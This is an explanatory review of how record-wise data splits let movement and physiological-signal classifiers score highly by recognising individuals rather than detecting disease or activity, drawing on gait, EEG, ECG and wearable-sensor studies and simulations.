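# Telling genuine generalisation from subject-identity shortcuts in machine learning on movement and physiological signals

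## Recordings, people and the two ways to split them

Machine learning on movement and physiological signals infers something about a person from a recording of their body. The recording may come from a phone's motion sensor, a microphone, an electrocardiogram (ECG, which records the heart's electrical activity) or an electroencephalogram (EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp). The output may be a diagnosis such as Parkinson's disease, an activity such as climbing stairs, or a number such as a symptom score. To train most of these models, developers supply signals labelled with the right answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match those labels.

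Gaits, voices and brain rhythms also differ from person to person, and the datasets usually hold many examples from few people. A model can therefore get the right answer by detecting the disease or activity, or by recognising the person and returning the answer that went with that person in training. The second method is called an identity shortcut, or identity confounding, and it does not work for anyone whose recordings were not in the training data. How the developers split their data largely determines whether a test reveals this shortcut.

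### From one recording to many records

A record is one labelled unit of data from one person, or subject. Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, took five-minute resting EEGs from 98 patients of a memory clinic. Half had Alzheimer's dementia, and half had memory complaints but no evidence of cognitive impairment. The researchers cut each recording into two-second segments. Each of the 19 electrodes was measured 250 times a second, so a segment is a grid of 500 by 19 numbers. A full five-minute recording yields 150 segments.

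Movement recordings also yield many records per person. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) used a public dataset in which 30 people carried a smartphone during six everyday activities. Each 2.56-second window became one record, described by 561 computed quantities, or features. This gave 10,299 records, about 343 per person. In other datasets, a record is a single stride, heartbeat or tennis stroke.

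Researchers cut recordings into pieces because neural networks need many examples and patients are expensive to recruit, but this doesn't add any people. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) cites a review of 65 smartphone studies with a median of 52 participants. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (Pinto Neto and Pinho, 2026) reviewed 264 studies, 46 of which reported only the number of recordings, images or signals, not the number of people. The other 218 had a median of 105 people.

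### Training, testing and what gets divided

A model may memorise its training examples, so its score on them is a poor guide to how it will perform on new data. Developers therefore fit the model's parameters on a training set and score it on a held-back test set. Many also keep a validation set for choosing settings such as the model's size or when to stop training.

Cross-validation gets more use out of a small dataset. In k-fold cross-validation, the developer splits the data into k parts, trains on all but one, tests on the part left out, and repeats until every part has been the test set once. The reported score is usually the average of the k rounds.

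A record-wise split assigns records to the training and test sets at random, regardless of who they came from. With 150 records per person and ten folds, about 135 of a person's records are in the training set and the other 15 or so are in the test set, so the model has already trained on records from nearly everyone it is tested on. A subject-wise split assigns people instead, which keeps all of a person's records in the same set. In leave-one-subject-out cross-validation (LOSO), a type of subject-wise split, each test set contains the records of a single person.

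Both kinds of split occur in movement research. The 2026 review *Machine Learning Applications for Wearable Sensor Data in Tennis and Padel* criticises several studies for splitting strokes at random when many strokes came from few athletes. *The Use of Machine Learning to Estimate Ground Reaction Forces During Running* reviews models that estimate the force of the ground on a runner's foot. In that review, 15 of 36 studies used leave-one-subject-out (LOSO) splits.

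For heartbeat data, cardiology researchers call a split "intra-patient" if the training and test beats come from the same patients, and "inter-patient" if they come from different patients. *Advances in machine and deep learning for ECG beat classification*, which covers 106 articles, recommends inter-patient results as the primary reporting standard. EEG researchers more often write "subject-dependent" for record-wise and "subject-independent" for subject-wise.

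### Reading the scores

Accuracy is the share of test cases that the model labels correctly. It can be misleadingly high when one label is common. If 90 of 100 records come from healthy people, a model that always outputs "healthy" has an accuracy of 90%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares labelled correctly within each class. Here those shares are 100% for healthy people and 0% for patients, so balanced accuracy is 50%, the chance level for two classes.

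Accuracy and balanced accuracy can differ noticeably. In *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation*, Khan, Sweet and colleagues (2025) classified emotional responses in DEAP, a public EEG dataset, on the scale from unpleasant to pleasant. When they chose features using only the training data, they obtained 62.2% accuracy and 59.4% balanced accuracy.

Most classifiers produce a score and then apply a cut-off to get a label. The AUC, or AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), measures how well the scores rank cases, without using a cut-off. It is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect ranking. At 0.75, the patient gets the higher score in three out of four patient–control pairs.

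For predictions of a quantity, the usual measure is R², which compares the model's squared errors with those of a constant guess:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

A perfect model has an R² of 1. A model that does no better than predicting the average for everyone scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

Changing the metric does not correct for a bad split. In an audit of Parkinson's models, *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) found that record-wise evaluation of voice data overstated AUC by 0.11 to 0.20. The AUC was still about 0.69 to 0.78 when training and test subjects were kept separate, so the voice models had learned something that carried over to new people. On a telemonitoring dataset, models with a modest R² under record-wise evaluation did no better on new patients than predicting the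 mean.

### Trait labels and state labels

A trait label is the same for all records of a subject. In a gait dataset, every stride of a patient is labelled "Parkinson's"; in the memory-clinic data, every two-second EEG segment is labelled with the patient's diagnosis. A state label varies between records of one subject. The smartphone volunteers sat, walked and lay down in turn, so one person supplied records under all six labels. Brookshire and colleagues also used about 128 hours of EEG from 14 epilepsy patients, in which an expert had marked 47 seizures. Each segment's label depends on whether it contains a seizure.

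Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding*, make the same distinction using the terms "single-class-per-subject" and "multi-class-per-subject". Their survey puts the Alzheimer's datasets in the first group and those for sleep stages, emotions, seizures and imagined movement in the second. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Your Medical Time Series Classification?*, don't require a trait to be permanent, only to stay fixed over the period in question. A Parkinson's diagnosis is thus a trait label, while whether the same patient has taken medication today would be a state label.

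The distinction matters because knowing who someone is determines a trait label, but knowing which epilepsy patient a segment comes from does not reveal whether that patient is having a seizure. A model may still benefit from earlier examples of the patient's seizures.

### Four people and their walking speeds

Saeb and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical study of four subjects, each with a constant walking speed. The two healthy subjects walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and the two with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each subject contributes ten records, and the model must diagnose the disease from speed alone.

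Suppose the model is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new record the label of the most similar training record. Record-wise testing might hold out one of the ten records from the healthy subject who walks at 0.4. That subject's other nine records, all at exactly 0.4 and labelled healthy, remain in the training set, so the model labels the held-out record correctly. The same happens for all 40 records, so accuracy is 100%. Accuracy would also be 100% if a coin toss had decided which of the four subjects were labelled as patients, because the model only has to match each speed to its subject.

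Now hold out all ten records of one person at a time:

| Person held out | Nearest remaining speed | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, 1.0 m/s | 0.6 (Parkinson's) | Parkinson's | wrong |
| Healthy, 0.4 m/s | 0.2 and 0.6, equally near (both Parkinson's) | Parkinson's | wrong |
| Parkinson's, 0.6 m/s | 0.4 (healthy) | healthy | wrong |
| Parkinson's, 0.2 m/s | 0.4 (healthy) | healthy | wrong |

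With a subject-wise split, accuracy falls from 100% to zero. Saeb and colleagues put the figure at roughly 50%, reasoning that the model will misclassify the slow healthy subject and the fast patient. A fixed rule that called everyone above 0.5 metres per second healthy would score 50%, because it gets the fastest and slowest people right and the two in the middle wrong. Ranking the four by slowness gives an AUC of 0.75, because the patient is slower in three of the four possible patient–control pairs.

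Zero, 50% and 0.75 all come from the same four people, so they provide little information about walking speed and Parkinson's disease. With four subjects, each person accounts for 25 percentage points of accuracy, and guessing by coin toss has a one in 16 chance of getting everybody right. Even the zero is weak evidence against speed as a sign of the disease. Removing one person leaves the opposite group in the majority by two to one, so a model that ignored speed and always returned the more common training label would also get all four people wrong. Having a thousand records per person instead of ten would not change any of this. The subject-wise test removes the false 100%, but the study still needs more people.

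### How common record-wise testing has been

Saeb and colleagues searched for papers published after 2010 that predicted clinical outcomes from smartphone or wearable sensor data. Of 62 eligible papers, 28 (45%) used record-wise cross-validation and 34 used subject-wise. Among the 47 papers that gave usable figures, the median classification error was 5.6% for record-wise papers and 13% for subject-wise ones. These were different papers on different tasks, so the split may not explain the whole gap. Citations hardly differed, with a median of 9 for the record-wise papers and 10.5 for the subject-wise ones.

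That count is old, but more recent ones do not suggest that the practice has died out. Sharma, Janakiraman and Chen (2026), in *Machine Learning Frameworks for Wearable-Based Stress Modeling in Naturalistic Settings*, examined studies from 2017 to 2024 that estimated stress in daily life. Same-person leakage was a relevant concern for 28 of them, and 13 of those (46%) did not explicitly address it. The resemblance to the older 45% is partly coincidental, because Saeb and colleagues excluded papers whose method they could not determine, whereas the 46% includes papers that did not mention leakage.

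The share of EEG studies found to keep subjects apart varies with the field and with what the reviewers counted. Brookshire and colleagues found that 17 of 63 deep-learning papers on neurological and psychiatric disorders unambiguously did so. In *The AHEPA EEG benchmark*, Miltiadous, Ntetska and colleagues (2026) graded 46 studies of one public dementia dataset and marked 11 as failing to separate subjects. They gave 22 studies the lowest grade, which also covered other faults, such as choosing features on the whole dataset. Studies with that grade reported a mean accuracy of 97% for telling Alzheimer's patients from healthy controls, against 82% for studies with the highest grade.

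In 58 of 101 emotion-recognition papers, Khan and colleagues found that researchers appeared to have cut trials into segments before dividing the segments at random, which put pieces of the same trial in both the training and test sets. This can drastically inflate accuracy, separately from any effect of subject overlap. On DEAP, accuracy was about 53% without cutting, but passed 90% when they cut each trial into six segments and came close to 100% with 60. It stayed around 52% however many segments they used when they kept all segments from a trial in the same set. They saw a similar rise when they recorded from a watermelon with EEG sensors and used random labels. A split that keeps trials together can still put the same person in both sets, so this count does not measure subject overlap alone.

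The recent review *Wearable Sensing for Personal Thermal Comfort in the Built Environment* covers 52 machine-learning studies that use wearable sensors to predict whether a person feels too warm or too cold. Median accuracy was 90% in the 28 studies that used k-fold cross-validation and 85% in the eight that used LOSO. According to the review, the difference comes from training on the same people who appear in the test set, although the studies differ in too many ways for a strict comparison.

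High scores are the norm in this literature. Among the Parkinson's studies that Pinto Neto and Pinho reviewed, the median accuracy was 95.3%. A model may score this high by detecting the disease, by recognising its test subjects, or by some mixture of the two, and the score alone does not show which. The question is how well a high test score predicts the model's accuracy on a new person, from whom it has no recordings.

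## How well movement and body signals identify a person

A model can recall a person's label only if the recording contains something that sets that person apart from the others. Such identity information can be anything in a signal, or in the features a model computes from it, that makes its owner recognisable. Most measurements of it come from biometrics, the field concerned with using fingerprints, faces and, more recently, heartbeats and footsteps in place of passwords and keys. Although developers of diagnostic models don't want their signals to identify people, they can use biometrics results to learn how much those signals reveal.

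### Where identity information comes from

Some identity information comes from anatomy. In *Modelling individual variation in human walking gait across populations and walking conditions*, Duncanson, Horst and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to recognise people from the forces under their feet. They mapped footsteps by the features one network had learned, with similar footsteps close together. Heavier, taller and male walkers tended to lie towards one side of the map. Sex and height still separated some groups of people of similar weight, but age showed no clear pattern.

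Habit, as well as anatomy, makes a person's movement distinctive. Healthy people walk differently even at the same speed in the same footwear, and *Perceptual-motor styles*, a review of personal ways of moving, attributes this to genes, development and learning. The review also describes an experiment in which people were told apart by the electrical activity of eight leg muscles during walking and pedalling.

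Signals from internal organs can also help identify a person. Photoplethysmography (PPG) uses a light sensor on the fingertip or wrist to track blood volume in the tissue. Each person's heart and blood vessels shape the resulting pulse wave, which is why *A Hybrid Deep Learning Model for Robust Biometric Authentication* (2025) treats it as a possible alternative to fingerprints. The shape of a heartbeat in an ECG and the strength of different brain rhythms in an EEG also vary from person to person.

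Recording conditions can also give away a person's identity. Fallahi, Arias-Cabarcos and Strufe (2025), in *Advancing Brainwave-Based Biometrics*, list hair length, small shifts of the sensors on the scalp, the headset and surrounding noise among the likely reasons why one person's EEG differs between sessions. If researchers record each person only once, each person has their own sensor position, and a model can use it to tell whose recording it is, even though sensor position is not a property of the person.

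### Three ways to measure it

An identity classifier is a model trained to identify which person a record came from. In closed-list identification, the researcher divides each person's records between the training and test sets, and the model assigns every test record to one of the N people on the list. The split is deliberately record-wise, to measure how easily a model can recognise people it was trained on. Chance accuracy is 1/N, or 1.8% for 57 people and 0.25% for 395. Accuracies from lists of different lengths are hard to compare, since a longer list offers more wrong answers.

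Verification means deciding whether two records come from the same person. The model gives the pair a similarity score and declares a match if the score passes a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off means accepting more impostors but rejecting fewer genuine users. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the cut-off where the share of impostors accepted equals the share of genuine users rejected. An EER of 0% is perfect, and 50% is chance.

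Because a verifier compares records instead of choosing from a list, researchers can train it on one group of people and test it on another. A low error then shows that the signal separates people in general. Closed-list tests cannot show this, even with recordings from different days. In *Learning Cardiac Features*, Thiebaud, Chauchat and colleagues (2026) point out that ECG identification across sessions easily reaches 99%, but the networks have already trained on an earlier session from every test patient. The equal error rate (EER) of a verifier also depends less on the number of people than identification accuracy does. When Fallahi and colleagues varied their test group from 2 to 99 people, the average EER showed no clear trend, although results for small groups were erratic.

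The intraclass correlation (ICC) needs no classifier. It is the share of a feature's variance that lies between subjects. Ugail, Wirt and Howard (2026), in *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, describe each measurement of a feature as a sum:

x_ijk = μ + α_i + γ_j + ε_ijk

Here μ is the overall mean, α_i is the amount by which subject i differs from it, γ_j is a shift that affects everyone in session j, and ε_ijk is what remains for record k. The variances of the last three terms give the ICC:

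ICC = σ²_α / (σ²_α + σ²_γ + σ²_ε)

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is 1 when people differ from each other but each person always produces the same value, as in Saeb and colleagues' example of four people who each walk at one constant speed. It is 0 when people don't differ on average. An ICC describes one feature, but a classifier can combine hundreds, so people may be easy to recognise even when no single feature separates them well.

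### Gait and footsteps

In *Explaining the Unique Nature of Individual Gait Patterns with Deep Learning* (2018), Horst, Lapuschkin and colleagues recorded 57 healthy young adults walking barefoot along a ten-metre path 20 times each in one session. Force plates measured the push of each foot in three directions, and infrared cameras tracked 62 reflective markers, from which software calculated joint angles. The researchers divided the forces by body weight and rescaled every stride to the same number of time points, to remove body weight and stride duration as easy clues. Most of their classifiers identified the right walker in more than 95% of test trials from the forces alone, and in at least 99.9% from the full set of joint angles. A linear support vector machine, one of the simplest models they tried, scored 100% on both.

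Layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a network's output back to the parts of the input that contributed most, showed which features of movement identified each person. These features differed between people. For one participant, they included how the ankle extended near the end of each step. For another, the main feature was how far the ankle bent while the foot was in the air. Most of the models relied on combinations of such features.

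Far less data can be enough to identify a person. Terrier (2020), in *Gait recognition via deep learning of the center-of-pressure trajectory*, used only the centre of pressure, the point under the feet where the vertical force acts at each moment. Thirty-six adults walked in their own shoes on a treadmill with built-in force sensors, and Terrier cut the recordings into segments of two strides. A convolutional network trained on 30 of the participants named the right person for 99.9% of 2,250 held-back segments, with three or four errors in a typical run. Terrier then retrained the network's last layers to distinguish the other six people, using a single training segment from each. In the median run, the network identified all 60 test segments correctly.

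Terrier attributes the high accuracy to the similarity of the training and test strides. Both came from the same treadmill walks, in the same shoes, with the final tenth of each recording held back for testing. In a further experiment with all 36 participants, Terrier randomly labelled between 10 and 25 of them "authorised" and the rest "impostors", retrained the network on most of each person's strides, and tested it on the remaining strides. The average EER was 0.29%. Terrier calls this verification, but every test subject was also a training subject. The experiment is closer to a diagnostic study with randomly assigned diagnoses, and the network still learned the labels almost perfectly.

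Park, Lee and Koo (2021), in *Uniqueness of gait kinematics in a cohort study*, tested whether a classifier could tell if two strides came from the same person. They recorded four strides from each of 488 people walking barefoot. The best classifier was right for 99.71% of pairs, with an equal error rate of 0.27%. They estimated that a person in a random group of 300 would have a gait similar to about one other person's. For six components of the movement, variance within people made up between 3% and 18% of the total variance. But they used five-fold cross-validation on 5,856 pairs of strides without mentioning any separation by person, so the classifier may have trained on other strides from its test subjects.

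Duncanson and colleagues tested their networks on people who were not in the training data. They combined data from laboratories in Japan, Germany, Austria and Australia, with 185 people from each and ten recordings per person. They trained the networks to place recordings from the same person close together. In testing, they gave a network one earlier recording of each candidate, and it matched a new recording to the nearest of these. When the training and test subjects came from the same laboratory, the best networks identified the right person 89% to 100% of the time. Each test group had 37 people, so chance was 2.7%.

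Across all combinations of laboratories, accuracy ranged from 52% to 100%. The large drops occurred when the researchers trained on recordings of people walking barefoot at their preferred speed, then tested on recordings of people walking in their own shoes at three speeds. Training on the more varied recordings and testing on the barefoot ones worked well. Footwear may also explain why the Australian data gave the lowest accuracy when training and test data came from the same laboratory, since about 40% of those participants changed shoes between their two sessions. In an earlier experiment that Terrier reviews, accuracy for 92 people was 90.5% when they wore different shoes for the training and test footsteps.

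Gait can stay recognisable for a long time. *Perceptual-motor styles* cites two experiments that retested some of their walkers months or years later and identified more than 99% correctly. Recognition does not require a gait laboratory. *Sharing digital health data responsibly* describes a study, WristPrint, in which movement data from wrist sensors could identify people during walking, exercise and even stationary activities. *Does deidentification of data from wearable devices give us a false sense of security?* (Chikwetu, Miao and colleagues, 2023) reviewed attempts to identify people from wearable data. Managed Healthcare Executive's *De-identified studies are not as anonymous as some may think* gives the success rate in that review as 86% to 100%.

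### Brain activity

Ugail and colleagues measured identity information in four public EEG datasets. They cut the recordings into two-second segments and computed the power in five frequency bands at each electrode, each band's share of the total, and the differences between the left and right sides of the head. Studies that use EEG for diagnosis often use such features.

The main analysis covered 15 people, each with four sessions, on days 1, 7, 80 and 200. Averaged over 630 features, 70.2% of the variance lay between subjects, 2.4% lay between sessions, and 27.4% was residual. The mean ICC was therefore 0.702 (95% confidence interval 0.609 to 0.737). For most features, the between-subject share ranged from 33% to 91%. In a second dataset of 103 people with 14 runs each, 80.7% of the variance lay between subjects and 2.9% between runs.

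The 2.4% session share measures only the shifts between sessions that were common to everyone. A change specific to one person, such as the electrode cap sitting lower on their head on day 80, would go into the residual. The subject and session shares alone therefore make a person's EEG look steadier across sessions than it is.

A classifier trained to identify 15 people from day 1 recordings had a balanced accuracy of 0.987 on other segments from the same day, about 0.81 on day 7 and 0.750 on day 200. Chance was 0.067. Accuracy fell by almost 18 percentage points in the first six days, but by only six more over the following six months. A likelier explanation than simple drift over time is that part of what identified people on day 1 was specific to that session, such as the fit of the cap or how alert they were, while the rest was stable for months. Drift would have caused a more gradual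 loss.

Ugail and colleagues also ran closed-list identification on each dataset, splitting every person's segments 70/30 between training and test sets:

| EEG dataset | People | Electrodes | Balanced accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression patients and controls at rest | 63 | 19 | 0.939 | 0.016 |
| Imagined signatures, consumer headset | 39 (70 recorded) | 5 | 0.699 | 0.026 |
| Looking for faces in rapid image sequences | 395 | 57 | 0.405 | 0.003 |
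| Rest and movement tasks | 103 | 64 | 0.941 | 0.010 |

The 0.405 is about 160 times chance, though it is lower than the other figures. The classifier's top five guesses included the right person 91% of the time.

For verification, the researchers trained on some people and tested on others. The AUC was at least 0.999 in all four datasets. Even a plain distance between feature values, with no training, gave at least 0.982. But this was an easy version of the task, because they compared the average of half of a person's segments with the average of the other half. For 380 of the 395 people in the largest dataset, both halves came from the same session.

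Fallahi and colleagues tested a harder task, comparing one-second samples from different sessions. In their tuning experiments, with 15 people, the best equal error rate (EER) was 29% using spectral power and 8% using a neural network. On 100 new people, that network's EER was 10.3%. Spectral features can identify people almost perfectly within a recording, but they do much worse on short samples from different days.

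A change of task also makes recognition harder. In the 103-person dataset, Ugail and colleagues trained an identity classifier on resting EEG and tested it on movement tasks. Balanced accuracy was 0.504, far below the 0.941 in the table but still about 52 times chance. *EEG-Based Biometric verification in Epilepsy* (2026) similarly reports that errors generally rose when the two recordings involved different stimuli and rose further when they came from different protocols.

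With the five-electrode headset, recognition did not carry over between tasks. Ugail and colleagues trained on segments in which people imagined genuine signatures and tested on imagined forgeries. Balanced accuracy was 0.016, slightly below chance. They suggest that five electrodes capture too little and that the two tasks differ too much. The small number of electrodes cannot fully explain the result, because the same headset gave 0.699 in the closed-list test.

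Exporting that dataset also removed digits from its long numeric subject codes, so some people now share a code and the 70 subjects appear as 39. Some of those 39 are therefore probably several people. Ugail and colleagues call the result provisional, and it is weak evidence that simple headsets protect against identity shortcuts.

### What an identity classifier cannot show

With data from a single session, an identity classifier cannot separate the person from the way the sensors were fitted. In the gait experiment with 57 people, the joint angles depended on where an assessor had placed the markers, and each participant had only one fitting. A classifier could have recognised the walk, the marker positions or both. The force results do not have this problem because the force plates were in the floor, but they also came from a single session.

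Thiebaud and colleagues' ECG results suggest how large the effect of fitting can be. They used exercise tests from 1,651 hospital patients, 128 of whom had at least two tests, typically about a year apart. Their networks judged whether two heartbeats came from the same patient, and the test patients were not in the training set. An ECG has several leads, each of which shows the heart's activity from a different angle. The researchers either fed eight leads into one network or trained a separate network on each lead and averaged the eight scores:

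| Method | EER within a session | EER across sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Eight leads in one network | 1.7% | 16.4% |
| Eight networks, scores averaged | 1.0% | 5.6% |

The best single lead had an EER of 13.5% across sessions, so giving one network seven more leads made it worse at recognising patients on another day. The researchers suggest that the joint network learned the electrode layout as well as the heart's activity, because the relationships between leads depend partly on where the electrodes sit. They did not move electrodes to test this, but the results are consistent with it. Exercise affected recognition less. When they compared beats at rest with beats at peak effort in the same session, the averaged networks had an EER of 1.7%, even though the mean heart rate rose from 85 to 136 beats per minute.

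Fallahi and colleagues found a comparable effect in 6,007 EEG sessions from 345 people, recorded with three types of headset. The equal error rate (EER) was 6.7% for sessions a day apart and 14.3% after a year. In a plot of the learned features, each person's samples clustered by session, and recordings from one headset formed a separate cluster. Comparing a person's recordings across the two similar headsets gave an EER of about 12.5%. Comparing recordings from either of those headsets with recordings from the third gave 39% to 44%, not far from the 50% expected from guessing.

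Few of the training subjects in that last comparison had used both headsets, so the network had little chance to learn which differences came from the equipment. *Digital wearable insole-based identification of knee arthropathies and gait signatures* illustrates the same point with face recognition, where a model learns that hats and sunglasses aren't part of a face only if it trains on pictures of the same people with and without them.

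Pulse and heart recordings also become harder to match across sessions. Sancho, Alesanco and García (2018) tested pulse signals over several time gaps in *Biometric Authentication Using the PPG*, and *Transcending Conventional Biometry Frontiers* reports that their equal error rates ranged from 6.9% to 20.8%. *Biometric Recognition*, a review of ECG methods, notes significantly higher errors across sessions, where posture, heart rate and hydration may differ.

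In a record-wise test where a person's training and test records come from one session, a diagnostic model can match the person to their stored label by the position of an electrode just as reliably as by a brain rhythm. The source of the clue matters when researchers test the same people again on another day. Clues from how the sensors were first fitted mostly disappear, but clues from stable personal traits remain, so good results in a second session do not rule out an identity shortcut.

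High identification accuracy also does not show that another model uses identity information. Alharthi (2023), in *Explainable AI and Machine Learning Towards Human Gait Deterioration Analysis*, trained networks on the forces under people's feet to recognise healthy walkers, with an F1 score of 100%, and to grade the severity of Parkinson's disease, with F1 scores of 95.5% to 98%. (F1 combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its positive calls that are right.) These forces can evidently identify people, but the results do not show whether the severity network recognised its patients or detected their symptoms. Similarly, Ugail and colleagues found that identity alone could reproduce every diagnosis in their depression data, which shows that a shortcut would have worked but not that the diagnostic model used it.

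Signs of disease can also help identify a person. A limp, for example, may be a real sign of illness, and it makes a patient easier to recognise. If it persists across sessions, it adds to the between-subject variance used to calculate the ICC, as leg length does. A high ICC therefore doesn't show how much of that variance is irrelevant to the diagnosis, and a method that removed all identifying information would also remove the limp.

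A poor identification score does not prove that a dataset is safe from identity shortcuts, because a different classifier may identify people better from the same data. When Horst and colleagues used only the bending and straightening of the leg joints, one small neural network identified the person correctly in 68.5% of test trials, while a linear support vector machine did so in 99.8%.

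## How a classifier predicts the label by recognising the person

A diagnostic model can use identity information without naming anyone. It takes an identity shortcut whenever it labels a record by its resemblance to one person's training records, whether or not the record contains any sign of the disease. A decision tree, for example, divides the training records by cut-offs on their features until most records in each group share a label. If each person's records lie close together, many of these cut-offs will separate one person from another. Each final group then holds the records of one person or a few people with the same label, and a further record from any of them will fall into the same group and receive its label. Neural networks draw more complicated boundaries, but their training also rewards only correct labels, regardless of how the network reaches them.

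The shortcut works only under three conditions. Each person's records must be easy to tell apart from other people's, as they are in most gait and EEG datasets. Each person's label must be the same across their records, or at least easy to guess once the person is known. The people in the test set must also be in the training set, because the model has not learned a label for anyone else.

In their survey of EEG methods, Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which an EEG network trained in the ordinary way encoded more and more identity information during training. Li and colleagues add that models rarely rely on identity alone, since their accuracy on new people is often above chance.

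### How much accuracy identity alone can give

Take a dataset of N people, half of them patients, in which the signal contains no trace of the disease. A model matches each test record to a person in the training set and returns that person's label. Suppose it picks the right person with probability q, and its mistakes fall evenly on the other N − 1 people. A correct match always gives the correct label. A wrong match also gives the correct label if the other person belongs to the same group, as N/2 − 1 of the N − 1 others do. Adding the two cases gives:

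label accuracy = q + (1 − q) × (N/2 − 1) / (N − 1)

For 22 people and q = 0.9, the expected accuracy is 0.9 + 0.1 × 10/21, or about 0.95. A record-wise test would therefore give about 95% accuracy even though nobody could make the diagnosis from the signal.

| Share of records matched to the right person (q) | 4 people | 22 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
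| 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

If the classifier picks a person at random, q = 1/N and accuracy is exactly 50%. Setting q to 0 describes leave-one-subject-out testing, where the right person is never in the training set. Accuracy is then slightly below 50%, because leaving someone out makes their group one smaller than the other.

In a large dataset, a classifier that identifies the right person a fraction q of the time has a label accuracy close to (1 + q)/2, since about half of its wrong matches still have the right label. Even a mediocre identity classifier can therefore appear to diagnose people fairly well. In the largest EEG dataset that Ugail and colleagues tested, their classifier picked the right person out of 395 about 40% of the time. If half of those people had been randomly assigned a diagnosis, the same matches would have given the correct label about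 70% of the time.

In practice, a classifier tends to confuse people who have similar signals. Its accuracy is higher than the formula predicts if those people mostly share a label, and lower if they mostly have opposite labels. The formula still holds for any pattern of mistakes when accuracy is averaged over all ways of dividing the people into two equal groups, because any two people are in the same group with probability (N/2 − 1)/(N − 1).

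Combining a person's records into a single diagnosis by majority vote makes the problem worse. If the model matches 90% of each person's records to the correct person, the majority vote will be right for everyone, giving 100% accuracy per person even with no disease signal.

### A simulation with a real disease effect

The formula leaves out the disease and treats q as given. Saeb and colleagues simulated data that contained a real disease effect, and varied how much people differed from each other. Each record had ten features. The value of feature n in record r from subject s was:

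y_srn = a·β_s + b·u_sn + c·v_srn + d·ε_n

- a·β_s is the disease effect. β_s is 1 for patients and −1 for healthy people. The researchers set a to 0.5, so the two groups differ by 1 on average in every feature.
- b·u_sn is the variation between subjects. Each u is a random draw from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and it stays the same in all of a subject's records. A person's ten values of u work like a fingerprint.
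- c·v_srn is the variation within a subject, with a new random draw for every record.
- d·ε_n is noise drawn once for each feature, with d set to 0.1. It has no subject or record index, so it shifts everyone's records by the same amount and has no bearing on who can be told apart.

The researchers simulated between 4 and 32 people, half of them patients, with 100 records each. They varied b and c from 0 to 2 and trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, on half the data. They then tested each forest on the other half and on ten newly simulated people, and treated its error rate on the new people as the true one.

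When b and c were both small, the disease effect dominated and errors were low under either split. Raising b made people differ more from one another, which made the disease harder to detect in someone new. With few people, the subject-wise error rose sharply, as it should have, but the record-wise error did not, because the forest had already trained on records from nearly everyone in the test set and could recognise them. Overall, the subject-wise error stayed close to the true error, while the record-wise error was far too low.

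If b is 2 and c is 1, the variance between subjects is a² + b² = 4.25 and the variance within subjects is 1. Each feature then has an intraclass correlation of 4.25/5.25, or 0.81, which is similar to the averages for real EEG features in the previous section. But the disease accounts for only 0.25 of the 4.25, or 6% of the variance between subjects. The other 94% comes from differences between people that are unrelated to their health.

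The gap between the two splits was largest with few people, partly because the disease is hard to learn from so few. With b = 2 and two people in each group, the difference between the group averages on a feature has a standard deviation of 2 from chance alone, twice the real difference of 1. With 16 people in each group, it is about 0.7. A model trained on four people will mostly learn accidental differences between them, and predictions based on those differences count as successes in a record-wise test.

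More records per person do not reduce these accidental differences. Averaging 100 records cuts the random variation to a tenth of that in a single record, so the model can learn each person's fingerprint more precisely. But the extra records add no new fingerprints and no information about how patients differ from healthy people in general. This follows from Saeb and colleagues' equation. Their results do not test it, because they kept the number of records at 100.

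They attribute the smaller gap in larger samples to people becoming harder to identify. In the formula, too, the bias shrinks only if q falls, however large the sample. If q stayed at 0.9, a record-wise test on 1,000 people would still give 95% accuracy with no disease signal. With signals that identify people well, q may fall slowly. Ugail and colleagues, for example, still identified people correctly about 94% of the time in a dataset of 103 people. In the simulation, record-wise errors were still too low with 32 people.

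### Activities: when the label changes within a person

When the label is a state that varies within each person, knowing only who the person is may not help predict it. Still, when Saeb and colleagues classified the six activities in their smartphone dataset, record-wise testing gave an error of only about 2%. The error was already that low with data from two people and did not change significantly as they added more.

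Subject-wise testing gave very different results. With two people, a random forest trained on one predicted the other's activities with an error of 27%. When all 30 people were split into two halves, the error fell to 9%. With 30 folds, each forest trained on 29 people, and the error levelled off at around 7%. Training on more people made the model much better at predicting the activities of new people, but the record-wise error did not show this improvement.

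The record-wise advantage comes from having the test person's own examples of each activity in the training data. If a sensor reduces each stretch of movement to a single number, one person might walk at 2 and climb stairs at 4, while another, who moves more forcefully, walks at 5 and climbs at 7. A nearest-neighbour model trained only on the first person will label the second person's walking as climbing, because 5 is closer to 4 than to 2. Adding some of the second person's labelled records corrects this. The model then uses examples of how that person walks, which it would not have for a stranger, rather than a fixed label for that person.

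Later comparisons found larger gaps. Bragança, Colonna and colleagues (2022), in *How Validation Methodology Influences Human Activity Recognition Mobile Systems*, merged three public datasets covering 59 people and six activities. Accuracy was 98% in ordinary k-fold cross-validation and 85.37% when one person was left out at a time. They also used SHAP, which estimates how much each feature contributes to a prediction, and found that the models relied on different features under the two procedures. A list of important features from ordinary k-fold cross-validation may therefore be a poor guide to which features identify an activity in people generally.

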